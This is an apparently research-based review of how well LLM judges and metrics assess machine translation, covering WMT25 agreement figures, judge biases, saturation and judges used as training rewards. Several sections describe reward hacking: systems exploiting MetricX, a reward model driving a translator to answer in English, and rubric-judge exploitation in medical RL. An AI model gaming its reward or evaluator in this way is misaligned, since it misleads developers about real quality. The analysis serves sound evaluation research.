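TASER prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and GEMBA-v2 is an updated GEMBA that uses GPT-4.1 mini. YiSi-1 and BERTScore use a pretrained language model to compare the words in the output with those in the reference. Sentinel-src is a control that scores a translation from the source text alone. CometKiwi was hardly better than this control at ranking systems.

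GPT-4.1 and TASER-Ref share first place at the system level. GPT-4.1's ordinary pairwise accuracy was also 0.849, so it ordered about 15% of system pairs differently from the raters, which would be about 29 of the 190 pairs among 20 systems. In the earlier test of ESA, ESA and MQM raters disagreed on about 5% of pairs, though that test covered different systems. GPT-4.1's first place is a good reason to use it, with this prompt, for a preliminary ranking of similar systems in these languages. But the result doesn't show that its grade for a single translation is reliable, or that another language model would be as accurate. Mistral 7B, given the same prompt, reached an SPA of only 0.527.

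Kocmi and colleagues report on the same twelve judges in the multilingual instruction task, with averages over all 16 pairs. GPT-4.1 again came first, with 0.83 at the system level and 0.49 at the segment level. These values match the averages of Lavie and colleagues' figures over the same 16 pairs, so they aren't independent confirmation. Kocmi and colleagues also observe that the very large and closed models reached an SPA of at least 0.78, except for Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 0.72 despite its 400 billion parameters. The smaller models scored between 0.54 and 0.73.

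### How large a difference is worth believing

A developer who compares two systems with a judge also needs to know how large a lead must be before people are likely to notice it. Lavie and colleagues estimated this for each evaluator, pooling the 14 pairs with references. When GPT-4.1 scored one system 1.5 points higher than another on average, the lead had an 80% chance of being statistically significant in GPT-4.1's own scores. The lead had to be 6.1 points for an 80% chance that the human scores would also show a significant lead.

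A 3-point lead in the judge's scores can therefore be statistically significant but too small to reliably predict which system people would prefer. The significance test shows only that the judge would probably score the same system higher on other, similar segments, not that the judge is right.

Each judge needs its own threshold, because judges spread their scores differently across the 0 to 100 range. The threshold was a lead of only 1.9 points for DeepSeek V3 and 0.37 for Llama 4 Maverick. A threshold for Gemini would have to come from Gemini's own scores and human ratings of the same translations. Lavie and colleagues also warn that their thresholds don't replace significance tests or human evaluation.

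### Why judges did poorly on single translations

At the segment level, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the first three places, ahead of every language model. One reason is that the language models had no reference translation. TASER allows a fair comparison, since its versions with and without a reference both use o3. The reference raised segment-level accuracy from 0.499 to 0.549, close to chrF's 0.554. The gain at the system level was only 0.013.

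Ties are probably another reason for the low accuracy. Sentinel-src has to give all translations of a source the same score, so its accuracy of 0.193 is roughly the share of pairs that raters scored as equal. Picking winners at random would get half of the remaining pairs right, for an accuracy of about 0.40. Claude 4 reached 0.352 and Command A 0.382, probably because they often gave both translations in a pair the same whole-number score. About four in five of those ties would have been wrong. Both models rank systems well, so they are unlikely to be worse than chance at telling two translations apart.

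GEMBA-v2 supports this explanation. It uses a smaller model than GPT-4.1 but scored higher at the segment level, 0.533 against 0.489. Its developer's description is titled *Ten Judgments Are Better Than One*, which suggests that it averages ten scores, and averages of ten whole numbers seldom tie. But GEMBA-v2 may differ from the plain judge in other ways.

Lavie and colleagues call the baselines' success surprising, because trained metrics had done better in recent years. They suggest difficult source texts, long segments, fewer segments per language and a wider range of languages as possible causes, and ask for further analysis.

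Ties do little harm to a ranking of systems, as long as the judge usually favours the better system on the remaining segments. They are a much bigger problem for someone who needs to know which individual translations to correct.

### Do judges mark the same errors as people?

In another part of the task, evaluators marked the errors in each translation. Lavie and colleagues compared the characters an evaluator marked with those a rater had marked. Precision is the share of the evaluator's marked characters that the rater also marked, recall is the share of the rater's that the evaluator also marked, and F1 combines the two. A correctly marked character with the wrong severity earns half credit.

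Suppose the rater marks "Spanish" as a major error and the judge marks "speak Spanish". The judge has found all 7 of the rater's characters but marked 13, so recall is 1, precision is 7/13 and F1 is 0.70. If the judge also labels the error minor instead of major, F1 drops to 0.35.

For most language pairs, a second person rated the same translations, which gives a standard for comparison. GemSpanEval is a Gemma 3 model that Google fine-tuned on expert MQM marks, while the AIP team prompted OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. These are F1 scores in percent:

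| Language pair | GemSpanEval | AIP | Second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Japanese | 5.94 | 10.10 | 12.04 |
| English–Chinese | 6.07 | 8.87 | 12.31 |
| English–Czech | 10.10 | 9.85 | 18.24 |
| English–Italian | 9.41 | 11.86 | 30.57 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 20.60 | 4.63 | 77.96 |
| English–Maasai | 35.35 | 28.29 | 93.41 |
| Average of all available pairs | 13.47 | 11.63 | 47.48 |

On average, people agreed with each other far more than any program agreed with them. For Japanese and Chinese, though, two people agreed barely more than AIP did with one of them. Languages such as Maasai, where raters often marked the whole segment as wrong, raise the human average considerably. One such segment of 600 characters counts as much as 85 errors the length of "Spanish". So if a judge's marks differ from one rater's on an ordinary translation between well-resourced languages, that is weak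 evidence that the judge's marks are wrong.

The two entries also failed in different ways. GemSpanEval had an average precision of 27.68% and a recall of 10.87%, so it missed most of what the raters marked. AIP found more, with a recall of 20.21%, but its precision was only 9.75%, although its prompt instructed the model to report only errors it was confident about. A developer who converted AIP's marks into scores could therefore penalise many passages that raters had accepted.

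For the two language pairs with expert MQM marks, a version of xCOMET had the best F1 score on Japanese–Chinese (24.08%), and GemSpanEval had the best on English–Korean (13.20%). There were no marks from a second expert to compare these scores with.

For 2026, WMT chose a measure that matches each marked error with at most one of the rater's errors and averages over errors instead of characters. A segment marked wrong from end to end therefore counts as one error. Minor errors count a quarter as much as major ones. WMT planned to run Gemini 3.6 Flash as one of five baselines, which would directly measure how well a relative of Gemini 3 Flash finds errors.

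### Results by language

Some of the systems in the 2025 competition answered in the wrong variety of the target language. They wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, Serbian in Latin instead of Cyrillic script, or a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri. Lavie and colleagues tested how well evaluators could pick out catastrophic translations, those with a human score below 10, if each used its best possible cut-off. The figures are F1 scores in percent:

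| Evaluator | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98 | 78 | 86 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 84 | 58 | 55 |
| MetricX-25 | 77 | 37 | 49 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 |
| Sentinel-src | 76 | 18 | 8 |

The high scores for Egyptian Arabic mean little. An evaluator that flagged every translation would score 76% if about 61% of them were catastrophic, and sentinel-src, which has no access to the translations, also scored 76%. Claude 4 was therefore hardly better than an evaluator that flags everything. For Serbian, by contrast, both judges found many more of the failures than the metrics did. For Bhojpuri, GPT-4.1 scored far below the second rater and even below CometKiwi.

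LLM judges also depend less on good references than reference-based metrics do. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs where raters ranked the reference low with pairs where raters clearly preferred it to every system. chrF's SPA was 0.152 lower in the first group, while GPT-4.1's was only 0.030 lower. A judge that sees no reference is therefore a useful second opinion when the reference may be bad.

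The evidence for languages with little text is limited and mostly discouraging. GPT-4.1's SPA averaged 0.725 on the two pairs without references, Italian and Maasai, though the average doesn't show how much of the drop from 0.849 is due to Maasai. Lavie and colleagues also summarise a test on 12,768 human ratings for 11 language pairs with African languages. Most evaluators' correlations with the ratings were below 0.4, and for Portuguese–Emakhuwa they fell to around 0.1. chrF did about as well as MetricX-25 there.

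Kocmi and colleagues explain that the WMT organisers' automatic ranking of translation systems combined three neural metrics with two judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers used only chrF++, a lexical metric, because nobody had established that the others were reliable for those languages. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced new pairs from English into Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, which may provide more evidence. Still, even if all 16 pairs from 2025 were among the 1,414 directions in Liu and colleagues' test, they would make up about 1% of it.

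### When the system under test has trained on a metric

A judge can rank ordinary systems correctly for reasons that no longer hold after a system is trained on a metric. Suppose its scores depend more on fluency than on meaning. It still ranks ordinary systems correctly, because the ones that write fluently mostly translate accurately too. But if training on a metric leads a system to add fluent, invented clauses, the judge may score the worse version higher.

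Sentinel-cand, another of the controls, scores the translation without access to the source, so it can't check whether anything is missing or invented. Its segment-level accuracy on the pairs with references was 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1's 0.489. The tie problem lowers GPT-4.1's accuracy here, but the result still shows that raters' scores correlate with features visible in the translation alone.

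Kocmi and colleagues have a similar concern about LLM judges of summaries, which they suspect may rank systems by incidental features of the text instead of the qualities named in the prompt. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 91% of system pairs, yet it gave a perfect score to nearly every summary from several of the models.

The kind of error also matters. Lavie and colleagues describe CoDrift, a test set of translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. CometKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy often give such translations high scores. Liu and colleagues found similar added content after training on MetricX. Such errors may be too rare in ordinary output to affect an evaluator's SPA much.

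The most direct evidence on trained systems is more favourable to judges. Lavie and colleagues recalculated SPA after leaving out the systems that developers might have tuned on metrics:

| Evaluator | All systems | Without possibly tuned systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.834 |

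COMET and MetricX were less accurate when the tuned systems were present, as we would expect if those systems had learned to exploit them. The two judges were as accurate with the tuned systems as without them. This supports using a judge to check a model trained on a metric, but leaving out the tuned systems also changed the range of quality, because the remaining systems were mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. Command R7B, a small judge that developers are unlikely to have tuned their systems on, fell from 0.568 to 0.478.

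An average over many systems can also hide a serious error about one of them. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, and each system is in 19 of them. A judge that overrated one trained system in every comparison but ranked the other 19 correctly would still have a pairwise accuracy of at least 90%.

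## Biases of the judge that can hide or imitate a gain

If a judge scores every translation 5 points too high, the error cancels when a developer subtracts a model's score before training from its score afterwards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias that depends on the text, and random noise. The noise averages out over many segments, so, as with a metric, only a change in the bias distorts the comparison. Suppose a judge adds one undeserved point for every 10% by which a translation is too long. If translations are 20% too long both before and after training, the 2-point bias cancels. If training lengthens them from the right length to 20% over it, the measured change is 2 points too high. If training shortens them from 20% over to the right length, the bias hides 2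 points of real improvement.

Even a constant bias cancels out in a comparison only if it doesn't push scores past the end of the scale. On a 100-point scale, a judge that adds 5 points to every score will give 100 both to a translation that deserves 95 and to one that deserves 99.

### Preference for related models

Language models tend to favour their own output when they act as judges. A likely reason is that a model assigns a high probability to text similar to its own, and scores text higher when it finds it more probable. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links the preference to these probabilities, and other research in which judges favoured models that behave like them.

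In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked the answers. On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Even the models with some of the weakest answers favoured their own.

*MITRA-Swarm* (Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges on translations from Sanskrit into English. Both translators in the system are Gemma models. A Gemma 4 judge chose among the drafts and sent weak ones back for revision, and GPT-4o mini graded the finished translations. The Gemma judge's scores were higher than GPT-4o mini's in all 12 versions of the system, by 1.9 to 6.8 points out of 100.

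Bhardwaj and colleagues call this self-preference. But they had no translations from an unrelated model, and a judge that is lenient towards everyone would produce the same gap. These invented scores show what is missing:

| Judge | Gemma's translations | Another model's translations |
|---|---|---|
| Outside judge | 85 | 80 |
| Gemma judge, if it is only lenient | 90 | 85 |
| Gemma judge, if it prefers Gemma | 90 | 80 |

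Uniform leniency can't easily explain why the gap varied by almost 5 points between versions of the system. Part of the variation may come from selection, since the Gemma judge would tend to give high scores to drafts it had chosen. The variation is much larger than the 0.63 points by which GPT-4o mini scored the full system above the simplest version, so the Gemma judge could easily have ranked the versions differently.

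A judge may also prefer a related model's output because it is better. For this reason, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each judge's scores for its own output with "gold" judgments that stand in for true quality. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges on general tasks, also controls for leniency. It measures how much of a judge's preference for a related model is unsupported by human labels, then subtracts the same quantity for six control judges. After this subtraction, most pairs of judge and related model still show a preference.

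The evidence on Gemini as a judge of translations is mixed. In *DiscoX* (2025), OpenAI's o3 ranked its own translations first, although experts placed them third, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such bias. Gemini gave its own translations 69.66, above the experts' 61.35, but o3 gave the same translations 74.96, so Gemini's high score alone does not show self-preference.

*M-GATE* (2026) had models translate English sentences into another language and back, and asked three judges whether the meaning was preserved. It found that judges had a very small preference for models related to them, mostly in the Google judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When the judges scored their own exact model, the preference averaged 0.035 points on a scale from 1 to 5. But the judges compared English with English, and might have shown a stronger preference if they had graded the text in the other language.

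If a judge favors models from its own family, much of that bias cancels in a before-and-after comparison because both versions belong to the same family. The bias does more damage when a developer compares the trained model with a rival from the judge's family, because it can hide the trained model's real advantage. The usual remedy is a judge from an unrelated family, but that judge may be weaker in the languages being tested.

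### When the judge's family supplied the training data

Training can also make a model more similar to the judge. Google's open translation models (*TranslateGemma Technical Report*, 2026) learned partly from translations that Gemini 2.5 Flash had generated, and one of the rewards used later in training measured overlap with synthetic references. If a Gemini judge prefers Gemini's phrasing, it will score the trained model higher for using it. This bias doesn't cancel between the scores before and after training, because the model used such phrasing less before.

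The report does not show the size of the effect, because it evaluates the models with metrics and human raters rather than with a Gemini judge. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tests judges that can process images, offers a little evidence that a common origin matters. When judges built on Qwen rated other Qwen-based models, nine of the 12 pairings showed a preference for the related model. This evidence is weak because 12 independent coin tosses would give nine or more heads about 7% of the time.

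A developer can test for the effect by having Gemini and an unrelated judge grade the model before and after training. If Gemini's score rises by 6 points and the other judge's by 4, the extra 2 points may come from the common origin. They may also arise because Gemini spreads its scores more widely or detects improvements that the other judge misses. The developer would need human ratings of a sample to decide between these explanations.

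### References, length and fluent mistakes

A judge that receives a reference translation may reward similarity to it, even when a different wording is just as good. This can exaggerate the gain if the model was trained on references in the same style as the test references. Optimisation with a neural metric often moves the wording away from the references, and the same bias can then hide a gain.

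Giving Gemini 3 Flash a reference translation seems to make little difference to how well it agrees with people overall. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) used the model to grade translations that native speakers had also rated, and adding the reference changed the correlation with the human ratings by less than 0.07, sometimes up and sometimes down. This is reassuring about ordinary translations, but the correlation could also stay about the same if the reference made the judge more accurate on literal translations and less accurate on free ones. A developer can check for this by grading both versions with and without the reference, which doubles the number of calls.

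Many judges also favor longer text more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* compared twelve judges with human raters, and in most of its breakdowns by criterion and language, at least ten of the judges preferred the longer answer more often than the humans did. In translation, extra length can come from an invented clause or from a clause that the earlier version had wrongly left out. A judge biased toward length would reward both. That bias might also make Liu and colleagues' alignment term, which cut the average translation from 79 tokens to 65, look useless or even harmful.

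The usual remedy for length bias is to compare only translations of similar length or to adjust the scores for length statistically. Either method can also remove deserved credit for restoring omitted content. Counting additions and omissions by comparing each translation with the source avoids this problem but requires a bilingual reader or another judge.

Fluency can hide errors of meaning. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant offer in Chinese in which customers pay 75% of the normal price. When DeepSeek-R1 scored the translations separately, it gave full marks to both the correct "All menu items are 25% off today" and the incorrect "All menu items are 75% off today". When it received both in one prompt, it gave the correct one 10 and the wrong one 1.

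A judge that misses errors in fluent translations overstates the gain of a model that has only become more fluent. This is a particular risk when the model was rewarded for naturalness in training, as TranslateGemma was. Having the judge list errors by type may help, but it can still miss some.

### Order effects and full marks

In a pairwise prompt, the judge may favour a translation because of its position. Suppose that the trained model's translation is better in 60% of pairs. In 20% of all pairs, regardless of content, the judge picks whichever translation comes first, and otherwise it picks the better one. If the trained model always comes first, it wins

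$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.68$$

or 68% of the comparisons. If it always comes second, it wins 48%, and a real improvement looks like a slight loss.

*PRIMEAPE* averages the results of both orders. In the example, this gives 58%, which is on the correct side of 50% but still a little too close to it. Judging both orders doubles the number of judge calls. Choosing the order at random for each pair gives the same expected result without the extra calls, but with more noise. A prompt that contains several candidates needs the same precaution.

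Scoring each translation separately avoids order effects, but many translations then get the highest possible score, which Yang and colleagues call saturation. Across their seven test sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to 28–64% of translations when it scored them one at a time, and to 22–40% when it scored the candidates for a sentence together. For DeepSeek-R1, the range fell from 19–47% to 3–13%.

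If the old and new translations both get 10 out of 10, the scores show no change even if one translation is better. This saturation shrinks the measured gains and losses, especially for models that already translate well. Averaging repeated scores can break some ties, but not when the judge gives both translations full marks every time.

Scores calculated from error lists can bunch together too. In *MITRA-Swarm*, GPT-4o mini listed the errors, and a program deducted 25 points for a critical error, 5 for a major one and 1 for a minor one. In every version of the system, a tenth of the translations scored 80 or less and a quarter scored 84 or less. The full system and the simplest version tied on 308 of 999 verses. The full system's small average gain may still be real, since the lexical metric chrF++ also rose, from 29.27 to 30.33.

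GPT-4o mini also gave its own total score, which disagreed with its error list for 96.4% of translations. Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced the disagreement to 79.3%, but the scores from the two prompts correlated at only 0.47. A developer should therefore grade the old and new translations with the same prompt and version of the judge. Comparing new grades with ones saved from an earlier project could make a change in the judge look like a change in translation quality.

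### Languages the judge knows poorly

A judge that can't follow a language well may guess. If people prefer the new translation in 70% of pairs but the judge guesses in 40% of them, its result will be

$$0.6 \times 0.70 + 0.4 \times 0.50 = 0.62$$

so it reports a smaller gain than people would. The bias can also work in the opposite direction. A judge may recognise names, numbers and common phrases in a language without understanding how the sentence fits them together. A model that has learned to write these parts correctly would then look better than it is.

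In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Gemini 3 Flash's correlation with human ratings was above 0.86 for French and Indonesian, and at least 0.73 for Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. Even 0.73 is well above the 0.48 that the paper cites as typical between two human raters using ESA. Ukrainian is in the lower group despite having far more written text than Khmer, so the amount of text can't be the only reason for the difference. By contrast, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that judges are generally less effective than human annotators, especially at cultural common sense and at interpreting fluency and ambiguity.

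The remedy is to check the judge separately in each language. For Pali, the classical language of many Buddhist texts, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used judges on 3,000 items and checked the judges against 500 items that the author had labelled. Labelling as many items in each of 100 languages would take 50,000 labels. If only one person provides the labels, the check also depends on that person's taste.

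### Judges as rewards

A judge's biases matter more once a system is optimised to please it, because selection then favours whatever the judge overrates. Pombal and colleagues tested this with two judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, in their experiments with MBR decoding. These are the results for Chinese to English, where higher is better in every column:

| Decoding | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
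|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| MBR with COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| MBR with Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| MBR with InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

When Prometheus 2 chose the translations, its own score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF also fell. COMET and chrF make errors too, so their fall doesn't prove that the translations got worse. But the rise in Prometheus 2's score is no evidence that they got better, because it would have risen even if the judge's preferences had nothing to do with quality. InstructScore's score also rose slightly, and when InstructScore chose the translations, Prometheus 2's score rose. A developer who used one judge for selection and the other for evaluation would therefore have seen a higher score, whichever judge made the selection.

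### Ranking a group of translations

Saturation is a problem for GRPO because it learns from differences between the scores in a group. If a judge gives four translations 10 points each, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the judge instead compares the four and gives them 10, 9, 8 and 5, their distances from the mean are +2, +1, 0 and −3, so training can favour the best one.

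Yang and colleagues therefore built the group relative reward model (GRRM), a judge based on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. It receives the source and up to four candidates together, writes a comparison, ranks them and then scores them. They trained it on about 18,800 Chinese–English samples for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had provided the comparisons. They first had GRRM imitate these, then used reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on

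$$R_{\text{acc}} = \frac{\text{pairs of candidates ordered as in the labels}}{\text{all pairs of candidates}}$$

Four candidates form six pairs, so a ranking with five pairs in the right order scores 5/6. A tie counts as right only if the labels also have a tie.

On six outside test sets, five of them with human ratings, GRRM ordered an average of 64.4% of translation pairs correctly, compared with 60.2% for CometKiwi-XXL. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 56.2% when it scored translations separately and 70.1% when it ranked them together.

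On the remaining set, a collection of idioms, slang and specialist terms, Gemini's accuracy rose from 51.3% to 88.9%. This set has no human ratings. The test assumes that the expert's reference in each pair is better than the machine translation. It therefore counts giving both full marks as an error, so much of the increase may come from breaking ties. With human MQM ratings for English to German, the increase was smaller, from 58.9% to 65.6%.

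Yang and colleagues then used GRRM as the reward for training a translation model. For translation from English into seven languages, the model's average grade from DeepSeek-R1, which had access to human references, rose from 67.91 to 83.86. DeepSeek-R1 had not labelled the training data or supplied the reward, so its grades are better evidence than GRRM's own scores would be. BLEURT rose by 7.5 points, and MetricX-24 improved from 6.02 to 3.41.

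However, the gain of almost 16 points is partly due to a weak starting point. The translation model had first been fine-tuned only on Chinese–English data and scored 67.91, below the 72.51 of the standard Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The gain over that model is 11.4 points.

Two other judges, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-v4-Pro, also scored a GRRM-trained model above its starting point on the idiom and slang set. When GPT-5.6-Luna compared the GRRM-trained model directly with SeedX-PPO, another 7-billion-parameter translation model, it preferred the GRRM-trained model in 55.6% of cases and SeedX-PPO in 40.2%. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on a single judge. But the evidence for it comes from metrics and language models, and the human ratings test only how well GRRM ranks translations.

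For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained another reward model on Gemini's labels, this time to score each translation separately. Its rewards rose quickly towards the maximum. Another judge, gpt-oss-120b, graded the resulting translation model. The model's grade for Chinese to English rose from 85.50 to 89.01, but its average grade for English into the seven languages fell from 65.71 to 8.15 because it often answered in English. A developer who tested only translation into English would have seen an improvement.

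Training with GRRM avoided this collapse. An English answer probably stands out more when the judge can compare it with one in the right language. If all four candidates are in the wrong language, though, a ranking still rewards the best of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest combining the ranking with a measure of absolute quality.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Using a judge to choose among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, can also make it less independent, even if it is never used as a reward. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and the judge's average score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.8 points too high on average.

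Grading the chosen checkpoint on new sentences removes this random error but not a bias in the judge's scoring. If the judge scores long translations too highly and picks the checkpoint that writes the longest ones, it will overrate that checkpoint on new sentences too.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that a judge used in training can be a poor guide to when to stop training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. The reward came from a judge that checked each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the reward was highest at or near the end of training, but scores from three stronger models peaked much earlier. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the medical model did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

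*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from another model family to detect when a model is exploiting the judge used in training. Both judges grade the same answers every 20 training steps, and a growing gap between their scores is a useful warning. But if the developer stops training where the stronger judge's score is highest, that judge has helped to choose the model, so the final evaluation needs another judge or human raters.

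### Panels of judges

A panel of other LLMs can reveal errors that the training judge misses. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At each stage of training, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as satisfied and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% for medical answers. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

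A panel also dilutes the bias of any one member. If one of three judges overrates a related model by 3 points and the other two are unbiased, their average overrates it by 1. Leaving that judge out removes its bias, but also loses any useful information that only its scores provided. A panel of three costs about three times as much as one judge at the same price. *M-GATE* kept the cost down by choosing smaller models, which may be less accurate.

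Agreement within a panel doesn't show that its members are independent. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three models compare a medical model's answers from before and after it was trained with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%, and each of the three members favored the original overall.

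About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Without the rubric, the panel judged the trained model's answers to be more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The panel's three models come from different companies, yet the same incomplete instructions led them to the same conclusion. A translation prompt that told judges to check for missing content but didn't mention additions could mislead a whole panel in the same way.

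The models may also share weaknesses unrelated to the prompt. GPT-4o mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two models made the different kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions. Both come from OpenAI, which may explain part of the similarity. Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule out that their panel shares weaknesses with the training judges.

Gehrmann provides an example with judges from different companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had to decide whether the content of a summary came from the original article. They agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. The language models in this test matched the human labels on only 70% to 74% of summaries. If two judges were each right 72% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would agree on

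$$0.72^2 + 0.28^2 = 0.60$$

or about 60% of summaries. Some of the extra agreement may come from wrong human labels, since two correct judges would both disagree with such a label. But much of it probably comes from shared errors, because a metric trained specifically for the task matched the human ratings better than either judge.

Agreement among a panel of LLM judges is stronger evidence if the judges are known to miss different errors. Developers can test this by adding an invented clause to some translations and a wrong number to others, then checking which judges detect each error.

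## Gemini's check on a translation model trained with MetricX

MetricX supplied part of WALAR's reward, and xCOMET may share some of MetricX's errors, so Liu and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash grade LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca's translations from before and after training. They released the work as a preprint in March 2026 and published it in July in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

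The test sentences came from FLORES-101, a public test set that contains the same sentences in 101 languages. Each version of the model translated between each of seven languages (English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili) and all the others, in both directions. The published total of 1,414 directions is 14 × 101, so it probably counts some directions twice. English to Arabic, for example, would count once as translation out of English and again as translation into Arabic.

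Gemini received the source, a human reference and the translation. The prompt was the ESA-style one from WMT25, which describes four points on a scale from 0 (broken) to 100 (perfect), plus an instruction to score the translation "with respect to the human reference". Gemini had to answer with only a whole number, so nobody can check which errors lowered a score. A translation scored 0 if GlotLID, the language identifier, found that it was in the wrong language. An asterisk again marks scores with this kind of penalty.

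| Measure | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| spBLEU | 17.27 | 19.49 | +2.22 |
| xCOMET* | 64.97 | 71.34 | +6.37 |
| MetricX* | −7.42 | −5.40 | +2.02 |
| Gemini* | 57.25 | 67.03 | +9.78 |

The scales are too different to compare the changes directly. As a rough substitute, we can compare how much of the distance to a perfect score the training closed, which was 27% for MetricX*, 23% for Gemini* and 18% for xCOMET*. MetricX* has the largest share, as it would if training had inflated it, but the order is weak evidence because a one-point gain may not mean the same improvement everywhere on a scale.

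Gemini* and spBLEU cover every language in FLORES-101, but the two neural metrics support only some of them. For some languages, then, neither neural metric can be used to check Gemini's grades.

Liu and colleagues point out that the average score of 67.03 is above 66, the score for a good translation with only minor issues. But individual translations can score far from the average. If 60% of them scored 90 and 40% scored 33, which indicates significant issues, the average would be 67.2.

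LeiLiLab's *WALAR*, the public code repository for the method, claims that the trained model beat the starting model in all language directions. This may refer to averages rather than to every individual direction, because the preprint uses a similar phrase about language consistency to describe fourteen averages, such as English into everything else. Such an average can rise even if some individual directions in it get worse.

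Gemini graded only this pair of models. Training with WALAR also improved Qwen3-8B and TranslateGemma-4B, but their spBLEU rose by only 0.50 and 0.96 points, so the Gemini result covers the model with the largest spBLEU gain of the three.

### From a higher grade to a better translation

The rise of 9.78 points combines a change in quality with a change in Gemini's error. To conclude from it that the model translates better, we have to accept four premises:

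1. Gemini's scores follow translation quality in the languages tested.
2. Training with MetricX did not also make Gemini more generous than the translations deserve.
3. Both versions of the model worked under the same conditions.
4. The rise did not come from the rules for calculating the average.

### Can Gemini judge these languages?

Liu and colleagues say they chose Gemini because its family came first in the WMT25 evaluation task, but no Gemini model served as a judge in that task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well that year as a translator. Skill in translation is some evidence of skill in judging, but the preprint doesn't compare Gemini's scores with human ratings for any translation direction.

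The reference makes judging easier, because even a judge that is weak in Kannada can check whether a translation contains the same names, numbers and words. In languages where the judge is weak, though, its score may measure little more than loose word overlap with the reference, and it may penalise good translations that use different wording.

The Spanish reference for the tuberculosis sentence in the earlier examples translates KwaZulu-Natal as "Zululandia" and describes the disease as extremely resistant without mentioning drugs. A translation closer to the English could lose points for differing from this reference. This affects both versions of the model, so it distorts the comparison only if training changed how closely the output resembles the references.

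Many of the errors in Liu and colleagues' examples are crude enough for a judge with a modest knowledge of the language to notice. Several test sentences are about Jamie Siminoff, the head of the doorbell company Ring. In translating one of them from Chinese into French, the starting model called him "Westminster", while the trained model called him "Siminov". In a translation from English into Xhosa, the starting model described the shopping channel QVC as a television channel for drugs, and the trained model corrected this.

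In one translation from Chinese to Swahili, the starting model made a kind of error that metrics often miss. The source says that scientists used the drug ZMapp as a baseline in a trial and compared three other treatments with it. The starting model added a sentence explaining that this lets scientists examine how the other treatments work, and the trained model left that sentence out. Anyone who compares the Swahili with the source can see both the addition and its removal.

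These examples have xCOMET scores, not Gemini scores. Liu and colleagues chose them to illustrate improvement, so they don't show how common such corrections are, but they make it plausible that part of the gain comes from correcting errors that are easy to judge. It is much less certain that Gemini can tell an acceptable Xhosa translation from a slightly better one. A study of a related task, *Lost in Translation* (2026), also gives reason for caution. It tested judges that process images as well as text and found that even the best behave inconsistently across languages and that a model's size is a poor guide to its robustness.

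I accept the premise for languages with plenty of text, and for gross errors in many other languages. It remains an assumption for small differences in languages with little text.

### What Gemini may share with MetricX

Google makes both Gemini and MetricX. It built MetricX-24 on mT5, its multilingual language model. Gemini may have learned from much of the same web text and from the same WMT ratings as MetricX. Google may also have used MetricX to select translations for Gemini's training. The common owner is a reason to check for these overlaps, but doesn't prove any of them. A judge from another company could also have learned from the same public ratings.

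Gemini also differs from MetricX in ways that should make it a better check. Its prompt names the target language, but MetricX's input does not. Gemini also had a reference translation, which MetricX lacked during training. A bias toward longer text would have led Gemini to understate the gain, because training made the translations shorter.

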